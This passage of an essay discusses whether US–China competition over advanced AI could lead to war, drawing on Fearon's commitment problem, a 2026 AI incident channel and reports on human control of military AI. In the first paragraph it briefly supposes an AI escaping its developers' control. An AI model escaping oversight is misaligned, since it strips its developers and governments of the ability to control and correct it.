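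*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations to the period before one state develops superintelligence and concludes that the risk of war is significant, mainly because of the commitment problem. Talks between governments can do more about the other cause, which is that states misjudge each other. In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. If a Chinese data centre failed during an important training run, officials could use such a channel to ask about it before assuming sabotage. Officials could also use it to warn that an AI had escaped its developers' control.

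A channel for discussing incidents cannot make a promise binding. After the two presidents met in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. The dialogue could reduce the commitment problem only if it produced limits that each side could check for itself. If Koubi is right, the two countries would have to agree on those limits before either made a major breakthrough.
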